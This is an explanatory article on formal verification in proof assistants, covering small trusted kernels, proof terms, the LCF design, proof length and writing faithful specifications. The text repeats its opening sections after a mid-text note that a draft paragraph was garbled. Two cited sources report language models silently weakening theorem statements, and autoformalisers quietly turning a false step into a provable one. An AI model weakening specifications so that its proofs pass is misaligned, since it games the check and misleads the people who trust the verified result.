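# Formal verification with proof assistants: small trusted kernels, long proofs and clear specifications

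## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its *specification*, a precise description of what the program must do, written in a formal language that a computer can process. Engineers use it mostly for software whose faults would be serious or hard to find by testing, such as compilers, operating systems and cryptographic code. Two well-known examples are CompCert, a compiler for the C language, and seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, CompCert took about 42,000 lines of formal text and seL4 about 200,000 lines of proof.

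Few people could check that much formal proof by eye without missing something, so people, and increasingly AI systems, write formal statements and proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program that checks the proofs. Only one part of it, the *kernel*, determines whether a proof is accepted. Four proof assistants account for most of the work described here. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a program and the proof about it can be in the same file. Rocq, formerly Coq, is also both, and can translate its programs into languages such as OCaml and Haskell. Isabelle supports several logics, though most of its users, including the seL4 team, work in higher-order logic. HOL Light uses much the same logic and has an exceptionally small kernel of a few hundred lines of code.

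Most people who rely on a verified program did not write its proof and will never read it. What do they still have to read, and what do they have to trust? How much does the answer depend on the length of the proof, which may be two lines or thirteen million?

### The larger of two numbers

Suppose a programmer needs a function that takes two whole numbers and returns the larger one. That sentence is the *informal requirement*. It already leaves something open, since two equal numbers have no larger one, though most readers would assume that either will then do. In Lean the function looks like this:

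```
def larger (a b : Int) : Int :=
  if a > b then a else b
```

`Int` is Lean's type of whole numbers, including negative ones. The function returns `a` if `a` is greater than `b`, and `b` otherwise.

The specification of a function that returns the maximum of two inputs has two clauses: the result is at least as large as each input, and the result equals one of the inputs. *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, Prevosto's introduction to a specification language for C, and *Basic Usage*, the guide to the Rust verifier Prusti, both open with this function and these clauses. Both clauses are necessary. A function that added up the absolute values of its inputs would satisfy the first, and a function that always returned `a` would satisfy the second. Together they allow exactly one answer for each pair of inputs, but leave open how the function computes it.

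To prove that the function meets the specification, one writes a theorem that mentions both:

```
theorem larger_correct (a b : Int) :
    larger a b ≥ a ∧ larger a b ≥ b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Everything before `:= by` is part of the *statement*, which consists of the formal sentence to be proved and the definitions it uses. Here, it uses the definition of `larger` and Lean's own definitions of whole numbers and "at least". The inputs `a` and `b` have no particular values, so the theorem covers every pair of whole numbers.

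In words, the proof goes by two cases, because the program can take only two paths.

- Suppose `a` is greater than `b`. The function returns `a`, which is at least as large as itself and, by assumption, larger than `b`. It is also one of the two inputs.
- Suppose `a` is not greater than `b`. Then `b` is at least as large as `a`, and the function returns `b`, which is at least as large as both inputs and is one of them.

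Every pair falls under one case or the other, equal numbers under the second, and so the specification holds for all of them.

The last two lines of the theorem are commands that tell Lean to build this argument. The first replaces the name `larger` with its definition. The second splits the problem into two cases at the `if` and runs an arithmetic procedure on each. These commands are *tactics*, untrusted programs that search for or build a proof. They produce a *proof term*, which is a complete proof stored as data, and the kernel uses fixed rules to check that this term proves the statement. A faulty tactic may produce no proof, or a bad one that the kernel rejects, but it cannot make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

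Some proofs also use *axioms*, statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which most mathematicians take for granted, and users can add others. Lean's reference manual warns against adding them carelessly, because a false axiom makes it possible to prove anything, and Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the old ones. But Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list is short enough to read.

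If a program does not meet its specification, the proof fails. The Prusti guide shows this with a function that should return the largest of three numbers but contains a deliberate error: on one path it returns `c` although `b` is larger. The verifier, which looks for proofs automatically, marks the line and reports that the result might not meet the specification. The guide also runs the verifier on a function for the larger of two numbers, this time with no specification. Verification succeeds, but this shows only that the code is valid Rust and never aborts with a run-time error, so a function that returned the smaller number would also pass.

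### Proof and testing

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. If `larger 3 5` returns 5, the function is correct for that input. The tester can add a pair of negative numbers, an equal pair, or the same numbers in reverse order, but each test checks only one more case. Testing every case is impractical even for a function this small. Two 32-bit numbers form 2⁶⁴ different pairs, and at a billion tests per second, testing them all would take more than 580 years.

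In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra made the same calculation for the multiplication instruction of a university computer. The machine multiplied 27-bit numbers, which gives 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At about 2¹⁴ per second, running them all would have taken 30,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...", at least while the tester treats the program as a black box. He proposed using the program's internal structure to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must. The proof about `larger` does this on a small scale. The `if` creates two paths, so the proof has to cover only two cases instead of 2⁶⁴.

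Dijkstra's line is a little too strong. Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that a function with few enough inputs can be tested on all of them, and that this is a proof. `larger` has 65,536 possible pairs of 8-bit inputs, which a computer can test in an instant. One can also prove that a function behaves the same way on all inputs of a certain kind, then test one input of each kind.

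Wayne has a more serious objection to ranking proof above testing. A failed test usually exhibits a real bug, while a failed proof may mean only that the prover needed another hint. An hour of testing therefore often yields something useful, while the same time spent on a proof that remains unfinished often yields nothing. This seems right to me for a programmer deciding how to spend the afternoon, but it bears less on somebody who receives a finished program.

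The last paragraph above contains a garbled sentence, so here is the complete section again, to replace that draft.

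## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its *specification*, a precise description of its task in a formal language that a computer can process. Engineers use it mostly for software whose faults would have serious consequences or be hard to find by testing, such as compilers, operating systems and cryptographic code. Two well-known examples are CompCert, a compiler for the C language, and seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, CompCert took about 42,000 lines of formal text and seL4 about 200,000 lines of proof.

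Few people could check that much formal proof by eye without missing something, so a program called a *proof assistant* checks it. People, and increasingly AI systems, write formal statements and proofs in the proof assistant, and only one part of it, the *kernel*, determines whether a proof is accepted. Four proof assistants are in wide use. Lean is also a programming language, so a program and the proof about it can be in the same file. Rocq, formerly Coq, also combines the two, and can translate finished programs into languages such as OCaml and Haskell. Isabelle supports several logics, though most of its users, including the seL4 team, work in higher-order logic. HOL Light uses much the same logic and has an exceptionally small kernel of a few hundred lines of code.

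People who rely on a verified program usually did not write its proof and will never read it. What do they still have to read, and what do they have to trust? How much does the answer depend on the length of the proof, which may be two lines or thirteen million?

### The larger of two numbers

Suppose a programmer needs a function that takes two whole numbers and returns the larger one. That sentence is the *informal requirement*. It already leaves something open, since two equal numbers have no larger one, though most readers would assume that either will then do. In Lean the function looks like this:

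```
def larger (a b : Int) : Int :=
  if a > b then a else b
```

`Int` is Lean's type of whole numbers, including negative ones. The function returns `a` if `a` is greater than `b`, and otherwise returns `b`.

The specification of a function that returns the larger of two inputs has two clauses: the result is at least as large as each input, and the result equals one of the inputs. Prevosto's *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, an introduction to a specification language for C, opens with this function and these clauses. They are also the first example in *Basic Usage*, the guide to Prusti, a verifier for Rust. Both clauses are necessary. The first alone would allow a function that adds up the absolute values of its inputs, and the second alone would allow one that always returns its first input. Together they determine the result for each pair of inputs without prescribing how the function finds it.

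To prove that the function meets the specification, one writes a theorem that mentions both:

```
theorem larger_correct (a b : Int) :
    larger a b ≥ a ∧ larger a b ≥ b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Everything before `:= by` is part of the *statement*, which consists of the formal sentence to be proved and the definitions it uses. Here, those definitions are that of `larger` and Lean's own definitions of whole numbers and "at least". The inputs `a` and `b` have no particular values, so the theorem applies to every pair of whole numbers.

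In words, the proof goes by two cases, because the program can take only two paths.

- Suppose `a` is greater than `b`. The function returns `a`, which is at least as large as itself and, by assumption, larger than `b`. It is also one of the two inputs.
- Suppose `a` is not greater than `b`. Then `b` is at least as large as `a`, and the function returns `b`, which is at least as large as both inputs and is one of them.

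Every pair falls under one case or the other, equal numbers under the second, and so the specification holds for all of them.

The last two lines of the theorem tell Lean to build this argument. The first replaces the name `larger` with its definition, and the second splits the problem at the `if` and passes each case to an arithmetic procedure. These commands are *tactics*, untrusted programs that search for or build a proof. They produce a *proof term*, a complete proof stored as data, and the kernel uses fixed rules to check that this term proves the statement. A faulty tactic may produce no proof, or a bad one that the kernel rejects, but it cannot make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

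Some proofs also use *axioms*, statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and users can add others. Lean's reference manual advises care in doing so, because anything can be proved from a false axiom and Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the existing ones. Lean can, however, list every axiom that a theorem depends on.

If a program doesn't meet its specification, the attempt to prove it correct fails. Prusti's developers show this with a function that should return the largest of three numbers, but which they deliberately wrote to return `c` on one path where `b` is larger. The verifier, which searches for proofs automatically, marks the line and reports that the result might not meet the specification. They also run the verifier on the two-number function without a specification. It succeeds, but this shows only that the code is valid Rust and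 never aborts with a run-time error, so a function that returned the smaller number would also pass.

### Proof and testing

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. If `larger 3 5` returns 5, the function is correct for that pair. Each further test, such as a pair of negative numbers or an equal pair, checks one more case. Testing every pair is impractical even for a function this small, because two 32-bit numbers form 2⁶⁴ different pairs, which would take more than 580 years to test at a billion per second.

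In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra made the same calculation for the multiplication instruction of a university computer. The machine used 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At about 2¹⁴ per second, testing them all would have taken 30,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...", and that we have to look at the program's internal structure, which may allow an argument that if certain cases work, all the others must. The proof about `larger` does this on a small scale by using the `if` to replace 2⁶⁴ cases with two.

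Dijkstra's line is a little too strong. Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that if a function has few enough inputs, testing them all is a proof. For 8-bit numbers, `larger` has 65,536 pairs of inputs, which a computer can test in an instant. One can also combine the methods by proving that all inputs of a certain kind behave alike and then testing one of each kind.

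Wayne's more serious objection to ranking proof above testing is that a failed test shows a real bug, while a failed proof may mean only that the prover needed another hint. A little testing is therefore often useful when a little proof is not. This is a good reason for programmers to keep testing, but it matters less to someone who receives a finished program, because a proof the kernel has accepted holds for every input the theorem covers.

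The contrast also holds for real software. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, described how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean. The translation passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. "Correct" is always shorthand in this field, because, as Wayne insists, one proves that the code conforms to a specification.

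### What a person has to read

The Lean manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean checks the proof, but a person has to compare the statement with the requirement and judge whether it is *faithful*, that is, whether it means the same thing.

A statement can look right and fail this test. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n greater than 2. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because the variables range over Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the theorem. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If `larger_correct` also assumed that `a` is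 greater than `b` and that `b` is greater than `a`, the kernel would accept a proof of it for any function, since no pair of numbers meets both assumptions. This is a *vacuous theorem*, one that is true only because its assumptions can never all hold.

The risk grows with *autoformalisation*, the use of AI to translate informal mathematics or requirements into a formal language. The essay on machine-generated code warns that language models sometimes "silently weaken theorem statements" to make the proof easier. Its author had an AI write a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days.

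The reader also has to look at the *model*, the formal description of the program and its environment that the theorem is about. If the software that runs is Prevosto's C function, the Lean definition of `larger` is only a model of it, and the two differ. Lean's whole numbers have no upper limit, while C's usually have 32 bits. This difference is harmless for a plain comparison. If the programmer had instead tested whether `a - b` is positive, the proof about unlimited numbers would still succeed, but in 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around, subtracting minus two billion from two billion gives a negative result, and the function returns the smaller number. A C function can also change other data or run forever, so Prevosto calls even the two-clause specification partial.

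How much someone must read to know what has been proved depends on the statement and its definitions. In August 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, correctly stated, with 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the goal, which anyone who knows what a power is can follow. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. A reader can therefore confirm what was proved more easily for Fermat's Last Theorem, despite the length of its proof.

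### What a person has to trust

The *trusted base* is everything that, if faulty, could make an accepted result wrong. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, lists the logic, the kernel that implements it, and the underlying hardware and operating system. Anyone who runs the compiled program, rather than only reasoning about its source, must also trust the compiler. The base also includes axioms and models, but not tactics, however complicated they are.

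The essay on machine-generated code takes a narrower view, that the user needs to trust only the specification and the proof checker. This is nearly right for the setup its author has in mind, where the compiler has also been proved correct. But the user must still trust the hardware and trust that the model matches the world.

The trusted base doesn't grow with the length of the proof. The same kernel checks two lines or 13 million, though the longer proof needs a larger computer. The Xena post describes running out of memory while checking the Fermat proof and finishing on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. Length could still matter if the kernel has a *soundness bug*, a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. A longer proof has more steps that could trigger the bug, and if nobody has read the proof, nobody would notice a step that exploits it. Lean's developers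 recommend the same checking procedure for unreviewed AI-generated proofs as for possibly malicious ones. It can include an *independent checker*, a second kernel, written separately, that rechecks exported proofs. A false theorem would then have to get past both kernels. Anthropic ran the Fermat proof through one such checker, nanoda, which is written in a different programming language from Lean's own kernel.

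## How a small kernel can accept a proof nobody has read

A kernel can be small because it never has to find a proof. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof exists, but a program can always check whether a given proof is correct. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk) explains that a small set of rules is enough for mathematical reasoning, so a checker only has to confirm that each step follows one of them. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) calls programs that search for proofs "large and ugly", since their developers can always add another feature to prove a few more theorems.

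A proof assistant contains both kinds of program, and its designers have two established ways to make sure that a fault in the search cannot produce a false theorem.

### Keeping the proof or protecting the theorem

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began Automath, one of the first proof checkers, in the late 1960s. He argued that a checker can be small even when the proof takes up megabytes. A mathematician can then inspect the checker in the usual way, and anyone who still has doubts can run a different one. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small, independent program can check its proofs. The assistant must therefore produce the whole proof as a proof term, as Lean and Rocq do.

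At Stanford in 1972, Robin Milner's proof checker, LCF (for "Logic for Computable Functions"), stored each whole proof as a data structure and kept running out of memory. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recalls that the computer could address little more than a megabyte and that dozens of researchers shared it. After moving to Edinburgh, Milner designed a successor that kept only the theorems. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the early steps of a proof to make room for later ones.

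Once the steps are gone, the system needs another way to distinguish a theorem from a formula that somebody typed in. Milner used an *abstract data type*, a kind of value that programs can create only by calling a fixed set of functions. In LCF the type is `thm`, its initial values are the axioms, and the functions are the rules of inference. Milner and his assistants designed a programming language, ML, whose type checker prevents programs from making a `thm` any other way. HOL Light and Isabelle both use this design, which is called the *LCF architecture*.

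### One proof, checked both ways

Take a claim that needs almost no thought: from "A and B", derive "B and A". In Lean, one can write the proof term directly, without tactics:

```
theorem and_swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of propositions, and each proposition is itself a type whose values are its proofs. So `h : A ∧ B` means that `h` is a proof of "A and B", just as `a : Int` meant that `a` is a whole number. Lean can therefore check proofs by type checking, which many programming languages use to make sure that a function that takes a number is not given text.

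The proof uses three functions. `And.left` takes a proof of a conjunction and returns a proof of its left half, and `And.right` does the same for the right half. `And.intro` takes two proofs and returns a proof of the conjunction, in the order given. The kernel computes a type for each part of the term:

| Part of the term | Type computed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | A ∧ B | the theorem assumes it |
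| `And.right h` | B | right half of A ∧ B |
| `And.left h` | A | left half of A ∧ B |
| `And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)` | B ∧ A | joins a proof of B to a proof of A |

It then compares the last type with the statement. Both are B ∧ A, so the kernel accepts the proof.

Suppose the author had forgotten to swap the halves and written `And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h)`. Each part still has a type, but the whole term has type A ∧ B, which does not match the statement, so the kernel rejects it. The term `And.right (And.left h)` fails earlier, before any comparison with the statement. It tries to take the right half of A, but A may be any proposition and need not have halves, so the kernel cannot compute a type for the term. In ordinary use, the part of Lean that translates the user's text reports such mistakes before the kernel runs, but the safety of the result does not depend on that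 earlier check.

Constructing a proof term does not make it a valid proof. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, part of the documentation for Peano Lab, a teaching system with a 234-line checker, compares this to writing down 2 + 2 = 5, which does not make the equation true. Peano Lab requires a final check of every finished term because a sister project relied on its own tactics to report success, and those tactics reported a proof that did not exist.

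In HOL Light the same proof is a short program in OCaml, a descendant of ML. The comment beside each line shows the theorem that the call returns:

```
let h  = ASSUME `A /\ B`;;   (* A /\ B |- A /\ B *)
let hb = CONJUNCT2 h;;       (* A /\ B |- B      *)
let ha = CONJUNCT1 h;;       (* A /\ B |- A      *)
let th = CONJ hb ha;;        (* A /\ B |- B /\ A *)
```

Here `/\` means "and", and `|-` separates a theorem's assumptions from its conclusion. `ASSUME` returns the trivial theorem that "A and B" follows from itself. `CONJUNCT2` and `CONJUNCT1` extract the two halves, and `CONJ` joins them as "B and A". Each of these theorems keeps the assumption "A and B". *HOL Light Tutorial* (Harrison and Lee, 2025) shows that a user can even assume 2 + 2 = 5. This is harmless because the resulting theorem states only that 2 + 2 = 5 follows from itself.

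After the last line, `th` is a value of type `thm`. HOL Light in its usual form keeps no record of how it was derived, so the evidence for the theorem is that the value exists.

Different mistakes have different effects. If the user writes ``CONJ `B` ha``, OCaml rejects the line before running it, because `CONJ` takes theorems and the quoted `B` is only a formula. `CONJUNCT1 ha` runs but raises an exception, since the conclusion of `ha` is not a conjunction. If the user forgets to swap the halves and writes `CONJ ha hb`, there is no error. The result is the theorem that "A and B" follows from "A and B", which is true but not what the user wanted. Lean's kernel caught this mistake because it had the statement to check the proof against. HOL Light users normally get the same protection by stating their goal first and calling `prove`, which compares the finished theorem with it.

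A sceptic must trust different things in the two designs. With a stored proof, Paulson writes, sceptics need to trust only the logic and a checker that they may have written themselves. An LCF system provides no stored proof, so they must trust its kernel and the type checker of the language it runs in. In practice the difference is smaller, because Harrison and Lee describe an add-on that records HOL Light's proofs and exports them for a separate checker. Which design is safer remains in dispute.

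### Ten rules and three axioms

Harrison, in *HOL Light*, lists the entire logical basis of the system that he wrote: ten primitive rules of inference, three axioms and two principles of definition. The only logical symbol in the core is equality. The rules, in words, are these:

| Rule | Given | It returns |
|---|---|---|
| `REFL` | any term t | t = t |
| `TRANS` | s = t and t = u | s = u |
| `MK_COMB` | s = t and u = v | s(u) = t(v) |
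| `ABS` | s = t | the function taking x to s equals the one taking x to t |
| `BETA` | a function taking x to t, applied to x | this equals t |
| `ASSUME` | any proposition p | p, on the assumption that p |
| `EQ_MP` | p = q, and p | q |
| `DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE` | p, perhaps assuming q; and q, perhaps assuming p | p = q, without those two assumptions |
| `INST` | a theorem with variables | the theorem with terms in their place |
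| `INST_TYPE` | a theorem with type variables | the theorem with types in their place |

Nine rules would be enough, since `TRANS` follows from the others and is included for speed, according to a comment in the source code. To derive s = u from s = t and t = u without it, one uses `REFL` and `MK_COMB` on t = u to show that the propositions "s = t" and "s = u" are equal, then applies `EQ_MP` to that equality and s = t.

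Under the first axiom, extensionality, a function t equals the function that takes each x to t(x). The axiom of choice supplies an operator that picks an object with a given property if one exists. The axiom of infinity provides a type with infinitely many members. Everything else, including the whole numbers, is introduced by definition. A definition can give a new name to an existing expression or create a new type that copies part of an existing type. The kernel enforces conditions meant to keep definitions from causing a contradiction.

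Debian's *fusion.ml* (2012), a copy of this kernel's source code, is 671 lines long, including comments. Most of it handles types, terms and substitution, and the rules are short. `EQ_MP`, for instance, takes five lines. It checks that its first argument is an equation and that the equation's left side matches the conclusion of its second argument. If so, it returns the right side with the assumptions of both arguments. Otherwise, it fails.

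The same kernel file also exports a function called `new_axiom`, which turns any proposition into a theorem without proof. This is an exception to Harrison's statement that only the ten rules and new definitions can create theorems. The function adds each axiom to a list that users can print, and anyone who accepts a HOL Light result should look at that list.

Even "and" is a definition in HOL Light, where "p and q" means that every function of two arguments gives the same result for p and q as for "true" and "true". This definition is enough to build the functions used in the worked proof. To extract p from "p and q", `CONJUNCT1` applies the definition to the function that returns its first argument. This gives p = true, and p follows. `CONJUNCT2` extracts q in the same way, using the function that returns its second argument. `CONJUNCT1` and `CONJUNCT2` are ordinary OCaml functions outside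 the kernel, and they work by calling the ten rules.

Much larger tools work the same way. Harrison's `REAL_ARITH`, which proves inequalities about real numbers, is several dozen pages of code. Nobody has to read those pages to believe its results, because the code can create a `thm` only through the kernel. Harrison notes that a bug in the code would raise an exception or, at worst, return some other true theorem.

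Lean's kernel must also handle the definitions of new data types and compute whether two different-looking expressions are equal, according to *What is the kernel?*, a chapter of *Type Checking in Lean 4*. The guide describes writing another Lean kernel as "not an afternoon project", but feasible for an amateur.

### Why length does not weaken the result

A theorem is *valid* if its conclusion is true whenever its assumptions are. Suppose the axioms are valid and each rule returns a valid theorem whenever its inputs are valid. `EQ_MP` meets this condition because if p and q have the same truth value and p is true, then q is true. A logician can make a similar argument for each of the other rules, and only has to do so once.

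If a proof ended in an invalid theorem, it would have to contain a first invalid theorem. That theorem could not be an axiom. It could not come from a rule either, because the rule's inputs came earlier and were valid, which makes the output valid too. So the proof contains no invalid theorems. This is a proof by induction and holds for any number of steps, so the conclusion of a proof with 13 million lines is as secure as that of the four-line one above. HOL's *type thm*, the manual entry for the protected type in a related system, likewise describes the type's values as everything that one can reach from the axioms by the primitive rules.

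Human review does not work like this, because people check each step afresh and sometimes miss an error. If the chance of a missed error is p at each step, and the steps are independent, then the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A very careful reviewer might let through one error in every 10,000 steps, so that p = 0.0001. For a proof of 100 steps, the formula gives about a 1% chance that the reviewer has missed an error. For 100,000 steps, (1 − p)ⁿ is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000045, so the chance rises to 99.995% and the expected number of missed errors is ten. To reduce the risk to 1% for the longer proof, the reviewer would have to miss no more than one error in ten million steps.

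Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace this argument to the philosopher David Hume. Taken alone, it would leave mathematicians little reason to believe any long proof. Viteri and DeDeo answer that proofs are more like networks than chains. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. A chain of 200 steps then fails about 18% of the time. If the same steps form two independent arguments of 100 steps each for the same conclusion, both fail less than 1% of the time. People also reason backwards, trusting a doubtful step more when it leads to something they already believe.

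One study fitted a model of belief to the networks of 48 proofs written in Rocq and four written by people. For the theorem that four colours are enough for any map, the network had 12,407 claims. With an error rate of one step in a hundred, a single chain of that length would almost certainly fail, yet the average degree of belief in the theorem was 0.989.

The model measures confidence, though, and Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that it can describe false beliefs as well as true ones. Barendregt and Wiedijk mention several cases of misplaced confidence. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, stood for years before anyone found the error. The first proof of the classification of finite simple groups took up about 10,000 pages and relied on "well-known" results, some of which turned out to be invalid.

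In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) argues that mathematical practice still has ways of making informal proofs reliable. These help less with proofs about programs, which Barendregt and Wiedijk describe as long and boring, with cases nested inside cases. Each case typically covers a different path through the program, so a second argument seldom exists to catch a mistake in the first. Reviewers can't reason backwards from the conclusion either, because they don't yet know whether the program is correct. The simple formula is probably closer to the truth for these proofs.

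### What one faulty rule can do

The induction assumes that every rule preserves truth, and this has to hold for the rules as somebody programmed them. `ABS` shows how little it takes to go wrong. Before it turns an equation into an equation between functions, it checks that the variable x does not occur freely in the theorem's assumptions. Suppose the programmer had left out that check:

1. `ASSUME` gives x = 0, on the assumption that x = 0.
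2. The faulty `ABS` concludes, on the same assumption, that the function taking x to x equals the function taking x to 0.
3. `INST` puts 0 for x in the assumption, which becomes 0 = 0. `REFL` proves this, so the assumption can go.
4. Applying both functions to 1 gives 1 = 0.

If a fault in the kernel lets someone prove 1 = 0, they can prove anything, including that any program meets any specification. An error that a reviewer misses affects the proof it occurs in, but a kernel fault like this casts doubt on every theorem the kernel has accepted, until somebody fixes it and rechecks the proofs. Gordon reports a real case in which two users of the original HOL system found a condition missing from its rules for definitions.

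Length can therefore still matter a little, because a longer proof is more likely to reach the faulty code. If q is the chance that the kernel contains such a fault, the risk that it accepts a false theorem can rise towards q as the proof grows, but cannot exceed it.

Someone who deliberately looks for a fault in the kernel can trigger it with a short proof. Appel and colleagues designed their checker for this situation. A computer receives machine code from an untrusted sender, along with a proof that the code is safe to run, so a bug in the checker would be a security hole. The sender controls only the proof, because the recipient fixes the axioms and the statement to be proved.

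"A Trustworthy Proof Checker" describes a system whose whole trusted base is under 2,700 lines. Of these, 1,865 describe the logic, the processor and what "safe" means, and the other 800 or so are the program that checks the proofs and loads the code. The paper cites a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 2,700 lines would contain roughly one. A trusted base this small can still contain a bug, but it is short enough for a person to read in full.

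## Writing a specification that says what is wanted

A kernel cannot check whether a specification fits its purpose. As Fedorin (2026) points out in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, that usually depends on the world outside the program. Sorting is a useful first example because everyone agrees on its purpose, yet the obvious specifications fail to capture it.

### Sorting, in four attempts

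A sorting function takes a list and puts it in ascending order. The simplest specification is that the output is in order:

```
def InOrder (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort xs)
```

The sign ∀ means "for every", and `Nat` is Lean's type of natural numbers. `List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` is true of a list if no element is larger than a later one. So the definition requires the function to return a list in ascending order for every list `xs`.

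A function that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no elements to be out of order. Lean accepts a one-line proof:

```
example : InOrder (fun _ => []) := fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

*The Specification Spectrum*, an article on AI-written code, recommends property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of random inputs and checks that each output has some property. Its sample test for sorting is too weak, because it checks only that each element is no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list would pass, although it would fail the two ordinary unit tests that the sample test is meant to improve on.

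The next attempt adds that the output must have the same members as the input:

```
def SameMembers (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort xs) ∧
    ∀ x, x ∈ sort xs ↔ x ∈ xs
```

Here ∈ means "is in" and ↔ means "if and only if". The new clause rules out the function that always returns an empty list, but it doesn't constrain how often each number occurs. A function may still turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2], and if the numbers are payments, one payment is lost. Also requiring the same length is not enough, because the function could then return [1, 1, 2], which has the right length and the right members.

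What the author wants is a reordering, in which every number occurs as often in the output as in the input. Lean's library calls this `List.Perm`, for "permutation":

```
def Sorts (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort xs) ∧
    List.Perm (sort xs) xs
```

For the input [2, 1, 2], the attempts accept these outputs:

| Specification | Accepted outputs |
|---|---|
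| in order | any ascending list, including [] and [7] |
| in order, same members | [1, 2], [1, 1, 2], [1, 2, 2], [1, 1, 1, 2] and so on |
| in order, same members, same length | [1, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 2] |
| in order, a reordering of the input | [1, 2, 2] |

*Theory Sort*, an Isabelle file, has the same two clauses as `Sorts`, written in two lines. Both clauses are necessary, since a function that returns its input unchanged meets the reordering clause. *Specifications in Practice*, a set of course notes, also uses the two clauses and proves in Lean that a simple sorting program meets them. But its English explanation, which the kernel could not check, wrongly claims that a function returning the empty list would satisfy the reordering clause.

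For numbers, the two clauses allow exactly one output for each input, but for records they may allow several. Suppose a program sorts people by age, and the input is Ann (30), Bob (25) and Cem (30). Bob must come first, but Ann and Cem can follow in either order. A *stable* sort keeps records with equal keys in their original order. Someone who has sorted a table by name and then sorts it by age probably expects the names to stay alphabetical within each age, but the order of ties doesn't matter to someone who only wants the median age. The informal requirement, "sort these people by age", doesn't say whether the sort must be stable, so whoever writes the specification has to ask.

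If stability matters, the specification can be written like this:

```
structure Person where
  name : String
  age : Nat

def StablySorts (sort : List Person → List Person) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs,
    List.Pairwise (fun p q => p.age ≤ q.age) (sort xs) ∧
    ∀ k : Nat, (sort xs).filter (fun p => p.age == k) =
               xs.filter (fun p => p.age == k)
```

The specification now requires the output to be in order of age and, for every age `k`, the people of that age to form the same list before and after sorting. The reordering clause is no longer needed because the last clause implies it. If the people of each age are the same as before, the function has not lost, added or copied anyone. An author might still keep the reordering clause because it is easier to read than the last clause.

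Lean's merge sort library file, *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas*, expresses stability in other ways. One theorem states that using each element's position in the list to break ties does not change the output. Another states that elements already in order in the input keep that order in the output. Reviewers may find one of these easier to compare with what they want.

### Defects that a proof exposes and defects that it hides

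"The output is in order" has a *weak conclusion*, which makes the theorem easier to prove, and the author would see no sign of the weakness in a successful proof.

An *impossible assumption* makes the proof easier still. Lean's merge sort works with any comparison function `le`, and the theorem that its output is in order assumes that `le` is total: for all `a` and `b`, either `le a b` or `le b a` is true. Someone thinking of "less than" might add the assumption that `le a a` is always false. But taking `b` to be `a` in the definition of totality shows that `le a a` is true, so no comparison function on numbers meets both assumptions, and the theorem is vacuous.

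*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example produced by AI. Researchers gave Kimina, an autoformalisation model, the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). Kimina translated the step into Lean with `x` as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable. The researchers found silent corrections of this kind in every fine-tuned formaliser they tested.

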